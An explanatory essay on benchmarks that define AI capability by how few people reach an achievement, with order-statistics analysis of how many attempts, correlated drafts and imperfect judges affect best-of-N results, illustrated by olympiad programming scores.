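# Measuring AI against the rarest human achievements when output is cheap

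## What does it mean to define an AI capability by how few people have it?

Many of the milestones people use to track artificial intelligence (AI) are human achievements that few people reach, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, a score in the top 1 percent, a bestselling novel or a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A rarity benchmark is a capability threshold defined by how few people clear it. Rarity benchmarks appear in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most of the mental work people do), in surveys of experts and in public bets.

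A typical example comes from the research organisation AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. One task was to produce a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...". "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so the book does not have to be published or sold. The milestone requires only that a laboratory could produce a text that would outsell nearly everything else on sale in some week. It sets no standard for plot, prose or length, and does not limit how many drafts the laboratory may discard.

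### Two ways to read a score

Since the 1960s, educational testers have called this kind of comparison norm-referenced measurement, which means scoring people by their position relative to other test-takers. W. James Popham recounts the history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a 2014 article for ASCD, an American association of educators. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, so a trainee might place at the 98th percentile or the 30th. This method suited the air force, which had a limited number of places and wanted the best applicants.

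In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students master one small step before going on to the next. It worked so well that nearly all the students scored near the top, and ranking them became pointless. So in 1963 he proposed criterion-referenced measurement, which compares a score with a fixed body of knowledge or skill, regardless of who else has it. Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words. The criterion-referenced result is that a student can spell 90 percent of them. The norm-referenced result on the same test could be the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the other students spell. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, add that the standard of performance has to exist before anyone takes the test.

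The two terms describe ways of interpreting a score, and the same score can be read either way. A system that takes a six-problem mathematics contest may have solved five problems and also beaten 95 percent of the entrants. A rarity benchmark reports only how the system compares with the entrants, not how many problems it solved.

### Percentiles, medals, sales lists and "caliber"

Percentiles are the most explicit way to define a capability by how few people have it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparing them with people. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso")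 the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by demonstrating that performance on most cognitive tasks, and it doesn't have to be deployed. The paper proposes no test, and it leaves open which tasks count and how many of them a system must pass.

A percentile depends heavily on the reference population, the group against which it is computed. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they compare a system's English writing with that of literate, fluent speakers. Suppose that one adult in twenty can program and that a system programs better than half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers, which makes it Competent, but at the 97.5th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues do not seem to apply their own rule consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures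 are better than most people could draw, a comparison that includes the majority who cannot draw.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a successor framework from the same company, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) choose a different population, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would rate a system by the share of that sample it outperforms in each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, although they warn that a practical sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability. They consider beating the best person tested a somewhat stronger test, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum depends on one person, and a larger sample will tend to include someone better.

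Some definitions don't use the most capable people as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Others set a high percentile and add a cost limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. It fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level so that the standard doesn't rise as they begin to work with AI. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050.

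When a medal or rank defines the threshold, the threshold depends on who competed. The survey by Grace and colleagues included an item on matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. Olympiad medals are similarly norm-referenced, even though the problems have right answers, because the organisers set the cut-offs from that year's scores. Another survey item was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Luck plays a large part in any one poker tournament, so a great many players are "good enough to win" in the sense that they would eventually win if they kept entering.

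The bestseller item belongs with the sales lists, as does a question about a song good enough for the US Top 40. Forecasts for the bestseller have moved much earlier since the World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* (2018). In the 2023 survey, researchers expected even odds by around 2030, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Much of that shift was recent. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, the 2023 answers were about six years earlier than the 2022 answers (with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.7 years), the largest change for any task in both surveys. Each task drew only about 250 estimates, so the date is uncertain.

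Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have worked on a stricter-looking version of the question, which is about an event. In August 2025, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) was October 2029. It is a little odd that the event is forecast to come before the capability. This is surely partly because different people made the two forecasts, two years apart. But a book can also reach the list through a famous name, curiosity or bulk orders, so the event could happen without a text that is "good enough" in the sense the survey seems to intend.

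A "caliber" standard drops the actual prize and keeps its level. The best-known example is a bet of 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film, and two need an expert, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases. The other four lie at the limit of what the most proficient people can do:

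- write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- come up with "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The first three tasks must be done with little or no human involvement. The other seven are not enough for Brundage to win, so he also needs the judges to accept at least one prize-caliber work. The proof task, by contrast, is criterion-referenced. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage specified that success would mean 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. No comparable number exists for a Pulitzer-caliber novel, so a panel of judges whom both men accept will have to decide, and that will be as hard for them as for any literary jury.

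Marcus and Brundage also want the tasks to be feasible at modest cost, and suggest a budget of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If one draft of a novel cost ten dollars to generate, a million dollars would pay for 100,000 drafts, and the terms set no limit on attempts. But ten person-weeks is about 400 working hours, in which one person might read fifty novels. The bet is still open in December 2026, with a year to run. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance, but only 54 people had made forecasts, and AI has progressed rapidly in the nearly two years since.

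Expert surveys have also begun to use caliber standards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer. The corrected wording of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panelists to say in 2030 that this scenario is the closest match, so the figure is a forecast of other people's opinions and not the probability that AI will write such a novel.

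### A scale for the whole world population

A 99th percentile among programmers, a gold medal among teenagers and a place on an American sales list have no common unit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to supply one by taking everybody alive as the reference population. Their level for a task is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world population that would succeed at the task and B is the base of the scale. Turned round, p = B^(−L), so each step up divides the number of people who succeed by B. With B = 10 and about 8.2 billion people, the levels come out like this:

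| Share who succeed (p) | Level (L) | People worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 4.1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 820 million |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 82 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 82,000 |

Tasks below level 1 are "common", those from 1 to 2 "uncommon" and those from 2 to 3 "rare".

Finding p is difficult because nobody has test results from a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from published results on five sets of questions, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the public-domain reasoning test ICAR. They give a large language model each question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. The model then estimates what share of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.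 In one PISA question, pupils work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19 percent of the 15-year-olds in the sample got it right. Unadjusted, that figure would put the question at level 0.72. If the model lowered the figure to 8 percent worldwide, the level would be 1.1.

Romero and colleagues could not check such estimates against the world population, so they tested a smaller extrapolation, from a subgroup of test-takers to the whole sample. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, which covers many countries and subjects, it was 12 to 16 points, and the models' estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own success rates, with no model involved, correlated with the full sample's at about 0.83. The language models therefore appear to have ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty less accurately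 than the raw subgroup rates did.

Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, where most rarity benchmarks are. An error of three percentage points hardly matters for a question that half the world can answer. For a question that 1 percent can answer, it could turn 1 percent into 4 and level 2 into level 1.4. At level 5 there is almost no data. The original ICAR sample had nearly 97,000 people, and if they were typical of the world, about one of them would succeed.

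The base is also a problem, because no single B fits every dimension. The levels originally come from written rubrics that describe how demanding a task is on each of 18 dimensions, regardless of who attempts it, so they are criterion-referenced. Romero and colleagues measured how fast the estimated human success rate falls as the rubric level rises. They found a base of about 32 for the volume of a task, 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge and roughly 1 for comprehension. If those rates held all the way up, level 5 would mean one person in 34 million for volume and one in about 3,450 for knowledge. A base near 1 means that just as many people succeed at tasks the rubric rates as harder, which Romero and colleagues take as a sign that the upper levels of that rubric are too easy.

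The paper acknowledges that its estimating models lean towards Western and English-speaking norms, and that the errors grow with cultural distance. A world population also includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" on this scale may be easier to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. Even so, it is the most careful attempt so far to define what a claim of rarity means. It makes clear that the share p counts people, each answering under exam conditions, and that the formula does not include the number of tries a machine gets.

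### What people could infer from rarity

Defining a capability by rarity alone did little harm while only people wrote novels and proved theorems, because a rare achievement also indicated other things. It was a sign of difficulty, at least where many people had tried; few people can recite a railway timetable, but mostly because few have wanted to. It also suggested that the work had taken a lot of time. A novelist who needs two years for a book can write only about twenty in a working life, so a prize-winning novel could not have been chosen from ten thousand attempts. A rare achievement usually had market value, since buyers and employers pay more for what few can supply. It was also evidence of the person's effort or skill, which is why a university might admit a medallist on the basis of one contest.

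Abundance means that one more attempt or finished work costs almost nothing compared with what it costs a person. AI does not create abundance everywhere. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 a puzzle on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, a difference that a score alone does not show. The article also reports that some models with enough computing power can generate all the possible answers to such a puzzle and select the one that fits best.

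Where output really is abundant, rarity by definition no longer implies a high production cost. Rarity also stops being evidence of effort and becomes much weaker evidence of skill, because someone may have shown one success and discarded thousands of failures. Its link to market value is only partly broken. Some of the writers in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* foresee a market in which the human-written novel is a "luxury item" and AI fiction is cheap or free, so buyers would pay for scarce authors rather than scarce text.

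The rarity of an achievement is most reliable as a measure of how hard it is for people. A problem that one person in 100,000 can solve stays hard for people however many machines attempt it. But we can no longer infer that a system that has solved one such problem would probably solve the next one like it. That inference was reasonable for a human medallist, but for a machine it depends on how many attempts the success took, which can't be learned from a percentile, a medal or a place on a bestseller list.

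## Why do more attempts raise the best result without raising ability?

A single die lands on six about 17 percent of the time. The highest of ten dice is a six about 84 percent of the time, although each die is no more likely to land on six. A laboratory that generates ten thousand novels and publishes the best one benefits from the same effect.

The simplest way to calculate the size of this effect is to score the quality of every finished work with a single number and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean and the standard deviation, or spread, describe the curve. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. A system's ability is the curve itself, and each attempt is an independent draw from it. More attempts raise the best score so far but don't change the curve, so the millionth draft is no more likely to be good than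 the first.

### The expected best of N attempts

No simple formula gives the exact expected best of N normal draws, so Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares ways of computing it numerically. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the results are:

| Attempts (N) | Expected best, e(N) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |
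| 10 billion | 6.45 |

For a generator with mean μ and spread σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σ·e(N). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula e(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which is within 0.01 of every row up to a million. These are averages over many batches. The standard deviation of the best result from batch to batch is about 0.35σ for batches of 1,000 and about 0.25σ for batches of a million.

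The best of ten attempts is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but going from 10,000 attempts to a million adds only about 1.0. Growth slows because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. About one attempt in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, one in 32,000 more than four and one in 3.5 million more than five. Going from two to three therefore takes 17 times as many attempts, and going from four to five takes 110 times as many. For very large N, the expected best result, e(N), grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

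*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after K independent attempts, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K for any continuous distribution, not just the bell curve. So among a generator's first 10,000 drafts, about ten would be the best so far when they appeared. The next 990,000 drafts would contain fewer than five more.

### Spread matters as much as volume

Suppose that 1,000 human authors write one novel each, with a mean quality of 0 and a spread of 1. The best of them should be at about 3.24. A generator has a mean of −1, so its typical draft is worse than 84 percent of the human novels. To match the best human on average, it needs N drafts such that

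−1 + σ·e(N) = 3.24

The answer depends enormously on the generator's spread:

| Generator's spread (σ) | Drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 5 × 10^16 |
| 0.8 | about 10 million |
| 1 | about 53,000 |
| 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| 1.5 | about 260 |
| 2 | about 37 |

If each draft costs ten dollars, as supposed earlier for the bet between Marcus and Brundage, 53,000 drafts would cost $530,000, which is within the million dollars they suggest for each task. With a spread of 0.5, the 5 × 10^16 drafts needed would cost about $500 trillion even at one cent each, several times what the world economy produces in a year. That number of drafts is best read as "never", since it assumes that the bell curve holds 8.5 standard deviations above the mean, where nobody has any data.

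A laboratory could therefore make its best novel worse by making its generator more reliable. If training the generator to avoid bad drafts also removes the strange ones, the mean may rise while the spread shrinks. With 10,000 drafts, a mean of −1 and a spread of 1 give an expected best of 2.85. A mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 give only 1.93, even though the typical draft is better. The management paper *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* makes a similar point about groups of people. Earlier work had judged groups by the number or average quality of their ideas, but this paper measured them by their best ideas because most organisations want a few great ones.

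A generator with a lower mean than people also needs more drafts per person as the target gets rarer. If its mean is one standard deviation lower and the spreads are equal, it needs about 109 drafts to match the best of ten people, or 11 per person. It needs 53 per person to match the best of 1,000, and about 250 per person to match the best of a million.

### When the attempts resemble each other

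So far the attempts have been independent, but a language model that receives the same request ten thousand times may write much the same book each time. Let r be the correlation between the quality of any two attempts. With a spread of 1, the quality of attempt i splits into two parts:

X_i = √r·C + √(1−r)·Z_i

C is common to every attempt (a premise that all the drafts share, for example), and Z_i belongs to one attempt alone. Both have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) uses a version of this standard decomposition. Whoever picks the best draft can pick a high Z but has to accept whatever C happens to be. The expected gain from selection is therefore

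√(1−r)·e(N)

When attempts are correlated at r = 0.5, the expected best of 10,000 falls from 3.85 to 2.72, about the same as the best of 187 independent attempts. At r = 0.9 it falls to 1.22, about the same as the best of five or six. Correlation reduces the spread of results, and varying what the attempts have in common, such as the premise, can remedy this.

*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making language models' answers more diverse, gives a harsher rule of thumb. It counts k attempts as k/(1+(k−1)ρ) effective ones, where ρ is the correlation between their successes and failures. At ρ = 0.5, any number of attempts counts as fewer than two. *UpSkill* describes the rule as crude. The rule comes from survey sampling, where the aim is to estimate an average, and near-duplicates that vary slightly help much less with estimating an average than with raising a maximum.

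The correlation between attempts depends on the task. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics. Its attempts were already almost uncorrelated at a sampling temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Prompts designed to make the attempts more different only lowered the score. This may not hold for fiction, where a model's ideas can be similar in ways that a check for right answers would miss.

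### When the judge makes mistakes

Someone also has to find the best draft. Suppose that a judge's score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation τ. The scores then have a spread of √(σ²+τ²), and the top score lies on average √(σ²+τ²)·e(N) above the mean. Only a fraction σ²/(σ²+τ²) of that lead is quality, and the rest is luck in the judging. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain in true quality:

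σ²/√(σ²+τ²) · e(N)

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove the same result in another form in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. The gain in units of σ is ρ·e(N), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

If the judge's error is as large as the spread in quality, the gain shrinks to 71 percent of what it would be with a perfect judge. For the generator with mean −1 and spread 1, the pick from 53,000 drafts would be at about 2.0 instead of 3.24. The generator would need about 570 million drafts to match the best human, and the judge would have to read all of them.

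Together, the two corrections reduce the gain more than multiplying them would suggest. When attempts share a common part, they differ less in true quality, but the judge's error stays the same. With σ = 1, r = 0.5 and τ = 1, the gain is 41 percent of the original, compared with 50 percent from multiplying. The best of 10,000 then falls to 1.57, which a perfect judge could get from ten or eleven independent attempts.

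Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a rule that an imperfect judge needs N^(1/ρ²) attempts to match what a perfect judge gets from N. At ρ = 0.5, matching 10 attempts would take 10^4, or 10,000. The rule holds only for very large N, and they warn that at small N it can overstate the number needed by a factor of up to 24. Solving 0.5·e(K) = e(10) directly for K gives about 570 attempts.

A judge can improve the result by choosing among drafts and still usually miss the best one. According to Gwern's simulations, a judge's ratings must have a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality to give an even chance of picking the best of 100 drafts. As the number of drafts grows, that chance falls towards zero for any correlation below 1, although the quality of the chosen draft continues to rise.

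Some judges can only accept or reject. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for robots that propose several actions and carry out the one that a learned judge prefers. If 90 percent of proposals are good and the judge is right 90 percent of the time, choosing between two proposals raises the success rate from 90 to 97 percent. The paper's formula also implies a ceiling of 98.8 percent in this example, however many proposals the robot makes. For rare achievements the ceiling is very low. If one draft in 1,000 is good enough and the judge is again right 90 percent of the time, unlimited drafts raise the success rate from 0.1 percent to only 0.9 percent, because nearly every draft the judge accepts is not good enough. This is a large part of why extra attempts help more in a programming contest, where tests can check an answer almost perfectly, than in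 competing for a literary prize.

Selection can also make the result worse, which cannot happen with independent normal error. Reddy M and Karmakar ran a small test in which a computer searches for a four-step arithmetic program that turns given inputs into given outputs. When they ran each candidate and kept the best, the average score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When a crude learned judge chose instead, using only a program's length and the operations it contained, the score improved until about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. In a larger space of about 10 billion programs, results under a learned judge levelled off. In tests of language models as judges of code, a correlation of only about 0.12 still gave 74 percent of the perfect judge's result at 32 attempts. So when the normal model doesn't hold, ρ is a poor guide to the exact gain, which can be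 larger or smaller than the model predicts.

One cause of the deterioration is that wrong answers may vary more in score than right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a spread of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a spread of 2. With two of each, the best right answer averages 1.56 and the best wrong one 1.13. With 500 of each, the averages are about 4.0 and 6.1, so the selected answer is usually wrong.

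Another possible cause is a judge who is occasionally wildly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are heavy-tailed (extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve) and quality is not, then as the score cutoff rises, the average quality of the works above it approaches the average for all works, because almost every top score comes from a huge error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the cutoff rises. The two automatic judges they examined gave scores that looked roughly normal, which is mildly reassuring because a normal distribution is light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that picking the best of a limited number of attempts avoids the severe form of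 this failure for a class of moderately heavy-tailed scores.

### Why a percentile can fall while the k-th best rises

Making more works tends to raise the quality of the work at every rank, including the best. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) distinguishes a work's percentile, which is its position relative to the total, from its rank, which is its position counted from the top. If the number of new works doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the 90th percentile moves from the 100th-best work to the 200th-best, and the quality at that percentile stays the same. The 100th-best work gets better because it is now at the 95th percentile.

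For n normal draws, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact expected quality of the k-th best:

E(k, n) = n!/((k−1)!(n−k)!) · ∫ x·(1−Φ(x))^(k−1)·Φ(x)^(n−k)·φ(x) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of it below x. The integral runs over every quality x that the k-th best might have, with k−1 works above it and n−k below. When n is large and k is not tiny, the answer is very close to the quality that a share k/n of works exceeds.

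Now let volume rise and the mean fall. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 works at mean 0, followed by a million at mean −0.5, both with a spread of 1. The values work out as follows:

| Measure | 200,000 works, mean 0 | 1,000,000 works, mean −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| 10,000th best | 1.64 | 1.83 |
| 1,000th best | 2.58 | 2.59 |
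| 100th best | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Best | 4.53 | 4.36 |

Every percentile drops by exactly 0.5 because the whole curve has moved down by that amount, but the 10,000th-best work still improves. The higher volume multiplies the number of works above any fixed quality x by five, while the lower mean divides it by a factor that grows with x, from about 2.4 at x = 1 to 3.7 at x = 2 and 5.8 at x = 3. The number of works above 2 therefore rises from about 4,550 to 6,210, while the number above 3 falls from about 270 to 233. The k-th best work improves at ranks below about 730th place and gets slightly worse at ranks above it. For the single best work to hold its level, volume would have to rise about twelvefold.

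So the work at the 99th percentile would get worse while the 10,000th-best work got better. Reimers and Waldfogel find a similar split in Amazon's e-book data, where average quality fell but books ranked beyond the top 200 in each category and month improved.

The table treats the second period as a fresh set of works. If the machine-made works are instead added to an unchanged stock of human ones, the k-th best work can never get worse, even if every addition is worthless. Adding 4,000 worthless books to 1,000 ordinary ones leaves the 100th-best book unchanged, but the 90th percentile drops from that book to the 500th-best, which used to be the median.

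### If quality has a heavy tail

e(N) grows slowly because of the bell curve, and not everything people care about follows one. If the logarithm of a work's value is normally distributed, the value itself is lognormal, with a long tail of very large values. For a lognormal with a median of 1, the expected best of 10,000 is about 50 in Gwern's simulation, and the best of a million would exceed 130. The same increase in attempts raises the best much less on the original scale, from 3.85 to 4.86.

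Jones works out how fast the best result grows with the number of attempts, K, for several distributions of results. With an exponential tail, the best result grows in proportion to the logarithm of K. With a Pareto tail, where the share of results above x is x^(−β), it grows in proportion to K^(1/β). At β = 2, each hundredfold increase in attempts makes the best result ten times as large.

This weakens the argument that producing more drafts soon stops being worthwhile, but it may not change how many drafts are needed to match the best human novel. Going from a normal to a lognormal scale stretches the distances between works without changing their order. If the same stretch applies to human novels and machine drafts, the generator with a spread of 1 still needs roughly 53,000 drafts to match the best human novel, though its best draft is worth more.

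The number of attempts needed does change if the human and machine tails differ in a way that stretching the scale can't explain. Suppose human and machine quality both have Pareto tails with β = 2, and the machine's value is half the human value at every percentile. The machine then needs only four attempts for each human one, however rare the target is. But if human quality has a heavy tail and machine quality doesn't, extra attempts hardly help. It is hard to know which case applies to novels, because nobody has a measure of literary quality that works at the extreme.

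### If later attempts learn from earlier ones

The more serious objection is that attempts can build on earlier ones, as when an author revises or a research system uses its last result. Suppose a system writes 10,000 drafts in ten rounds of 1,000, and a perfect judge picks the best draft in each round. Draft quality has a standard deviation of 1, and after each round the mean moves a tenth of the way toward that round's best draft. Each round then adds about 0.32 to the mean, and the expected best of the tenth round is 6.2 standard deviations above the original mean. The expected best of 10,000 independent drafts is only 3.85 above it, and reaching 6.2 without learning would take about 1.6 billion drafts.

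The assumption that a tenth of the lead carries over is arbitrary, and with a noisy judge, less real improvement would carry over each time. Still, the example shows how quickly even modest learning overtakes simply making more attempts.

Jones describes a different way for attempts to build on each other, by recombining earlier ideas. With N ingredients, each either in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, so ten more ingredients multiply the number of draws by 1,024. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe then grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, rather than to its logarithm. But Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of these combinations weren't bad ones, like chicken ice cream. Somebody has to evaluate the recipes to find the good ones.

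Learning can also happen in the judge. Li and colleagues studied robots that can't see in advance whether a door opens by pushing or pulling, so the judge uses the results of earlier tries. In simulated tests with doors, drawers and similar objects, this system failed on 2 percent of objects, while a system that fed the same history to the generator and had no judge failed on 20 percent. In this case, the information from failed attempts was more useful for choosing the next action than for proposing it.

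When a system learns from earlier attempts, its ability rises along with its best result, because the distribution of its results shifts upward. The best result can also rise just because the system makes more independent attempts, but you can distinguish the two by looking at the average. If the last thousand attempts are on average no better than the first thousand, any gain in the best result came from making more attempts.

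## How much of a contest medal can be bought with extra attempts?

Programming contests are a good place to measure the effect of repeated attempts because their hidden tests can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly. Several teams have published scores for the same AI model with different numbers of attempts at the same problems, so it is possible to estimate how many points came from extra attempts and how many from a better model.

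### How the medals work

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. Contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days, with three problems a day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different input limits, so a program too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some of the points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the score for each subtask is the best that any of them achieved.

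Roughly the top 1/12 of contestants win gold, the next 1/6 silver and the next 1/4 bronze, so about half win a medal. The gold cutoff depends on that year's scores. Out of 600 points, it was about 360 in 2024, 438.3 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026.

A student's score is therefore also the best of several attempts. But a student has 100 minutes per problem on average, and using all 50 submissions would mean sending one every two minutes. A machine can easily use the whole allowance. The rules also don't limit how many programs it writes and throws away before submitting.

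### One model, with and without the limit

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training in programming, in the 2024 contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how o1-ioi chose its submissions. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, though a later passage in the paper gives that figure per problem.

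To sort the candidates, the model wrote programs that generate random test inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75 percent of the checkers accepted it. It then ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and grouped candidates whose outputs matched on all of them. Programs in the same cluster probably solve the problem in the same way or make the same mistake, so submitting many of them would waste attempts.

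The system scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public examples. It ranked clusters by the average score of their programs, and a cluster lost points each time the system submitted one of its programs. OpenAI had tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the top program from the top cluster. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could discard any candidate for a harder one whose answers on the easier subtask's inputs differed from those of the successful program.

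With 50 submissions per problem, chosen by clustering and ranking its candidates, o1-ioi scored 213 points. This put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Fifty random candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362.14 on the same problems, just above the gold line, because the contest's own tests could identify its best candidates. Clustering and ranking had closed only about 28 percent of the gap between 50 random submissions and 10,000.

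The 362 points would not have earned a medal, since no contestant gets 10,000 submissions. The score does show that the system generated good programs but often failed to select them. The contest's judge is nearly perfect, but a contestant can submit only 50 programs per problem.

Selection also raised o1-ioi's percentile on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. In simulated contests, the model did better than 93 percent of competitors. It reached the 96th percentile when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public examples, and the 98th with the full selection procedure. An earlier system from Google DeepMind, AlphaCode 2, wrote up to a million programs per problem to submit ten, and reached the 85th percentile. These percentiles measure a model together with its selection procedure and its budget.

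OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the 2024 problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest took place. OpenAI chose the submissions much more crudely than before, taking the 50 of 1,024 candidates per problem on which the model had spent the most computation. But o3 had learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow program that was simple enough to get right, then compared that program's answers with those of its faster one. Because some of the selection now happened within a single attempt, the number of attempts is a less reliable guide to how much trial and error went into a score.

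### What better selection can buy

OpenAI's models were closed, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, did something similar at the chipmaker Nvidia with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, forms clusters much as o1-ioi did but ranks them in a tournament. It represents each cluster by the program with the longest written reasoning. The language model compares two of these programs at a time and picks one as correct. GenCluster matches each cluster against ten randomly chosen others and ranks the clusters by number of wins.

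The team tried several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same 5,000 candidates per subtask, using the IOI 2025 problems:

| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Agreement with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest reasoning from each cluster | 446.75 |

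The selection method raised the score by as much as 147 points over random picks, a third of that year's gold medal cutoff. Picking the most common answer worked poorly because few candidates solve a hard problem, so that answer is usually wrong. Long reasoning hurt when used to choose among all the candidates, but it helped to choose within a cluster.

More candidates also helped, provided the tournament chose among them. Increasing the number per subtask from 50 to 5,000 added about 114 points, raising the score from 332.27 to 446.75. The higher score would have placed 26th and was about eight points above the gold threshold, but that is a thin margin from a single run.

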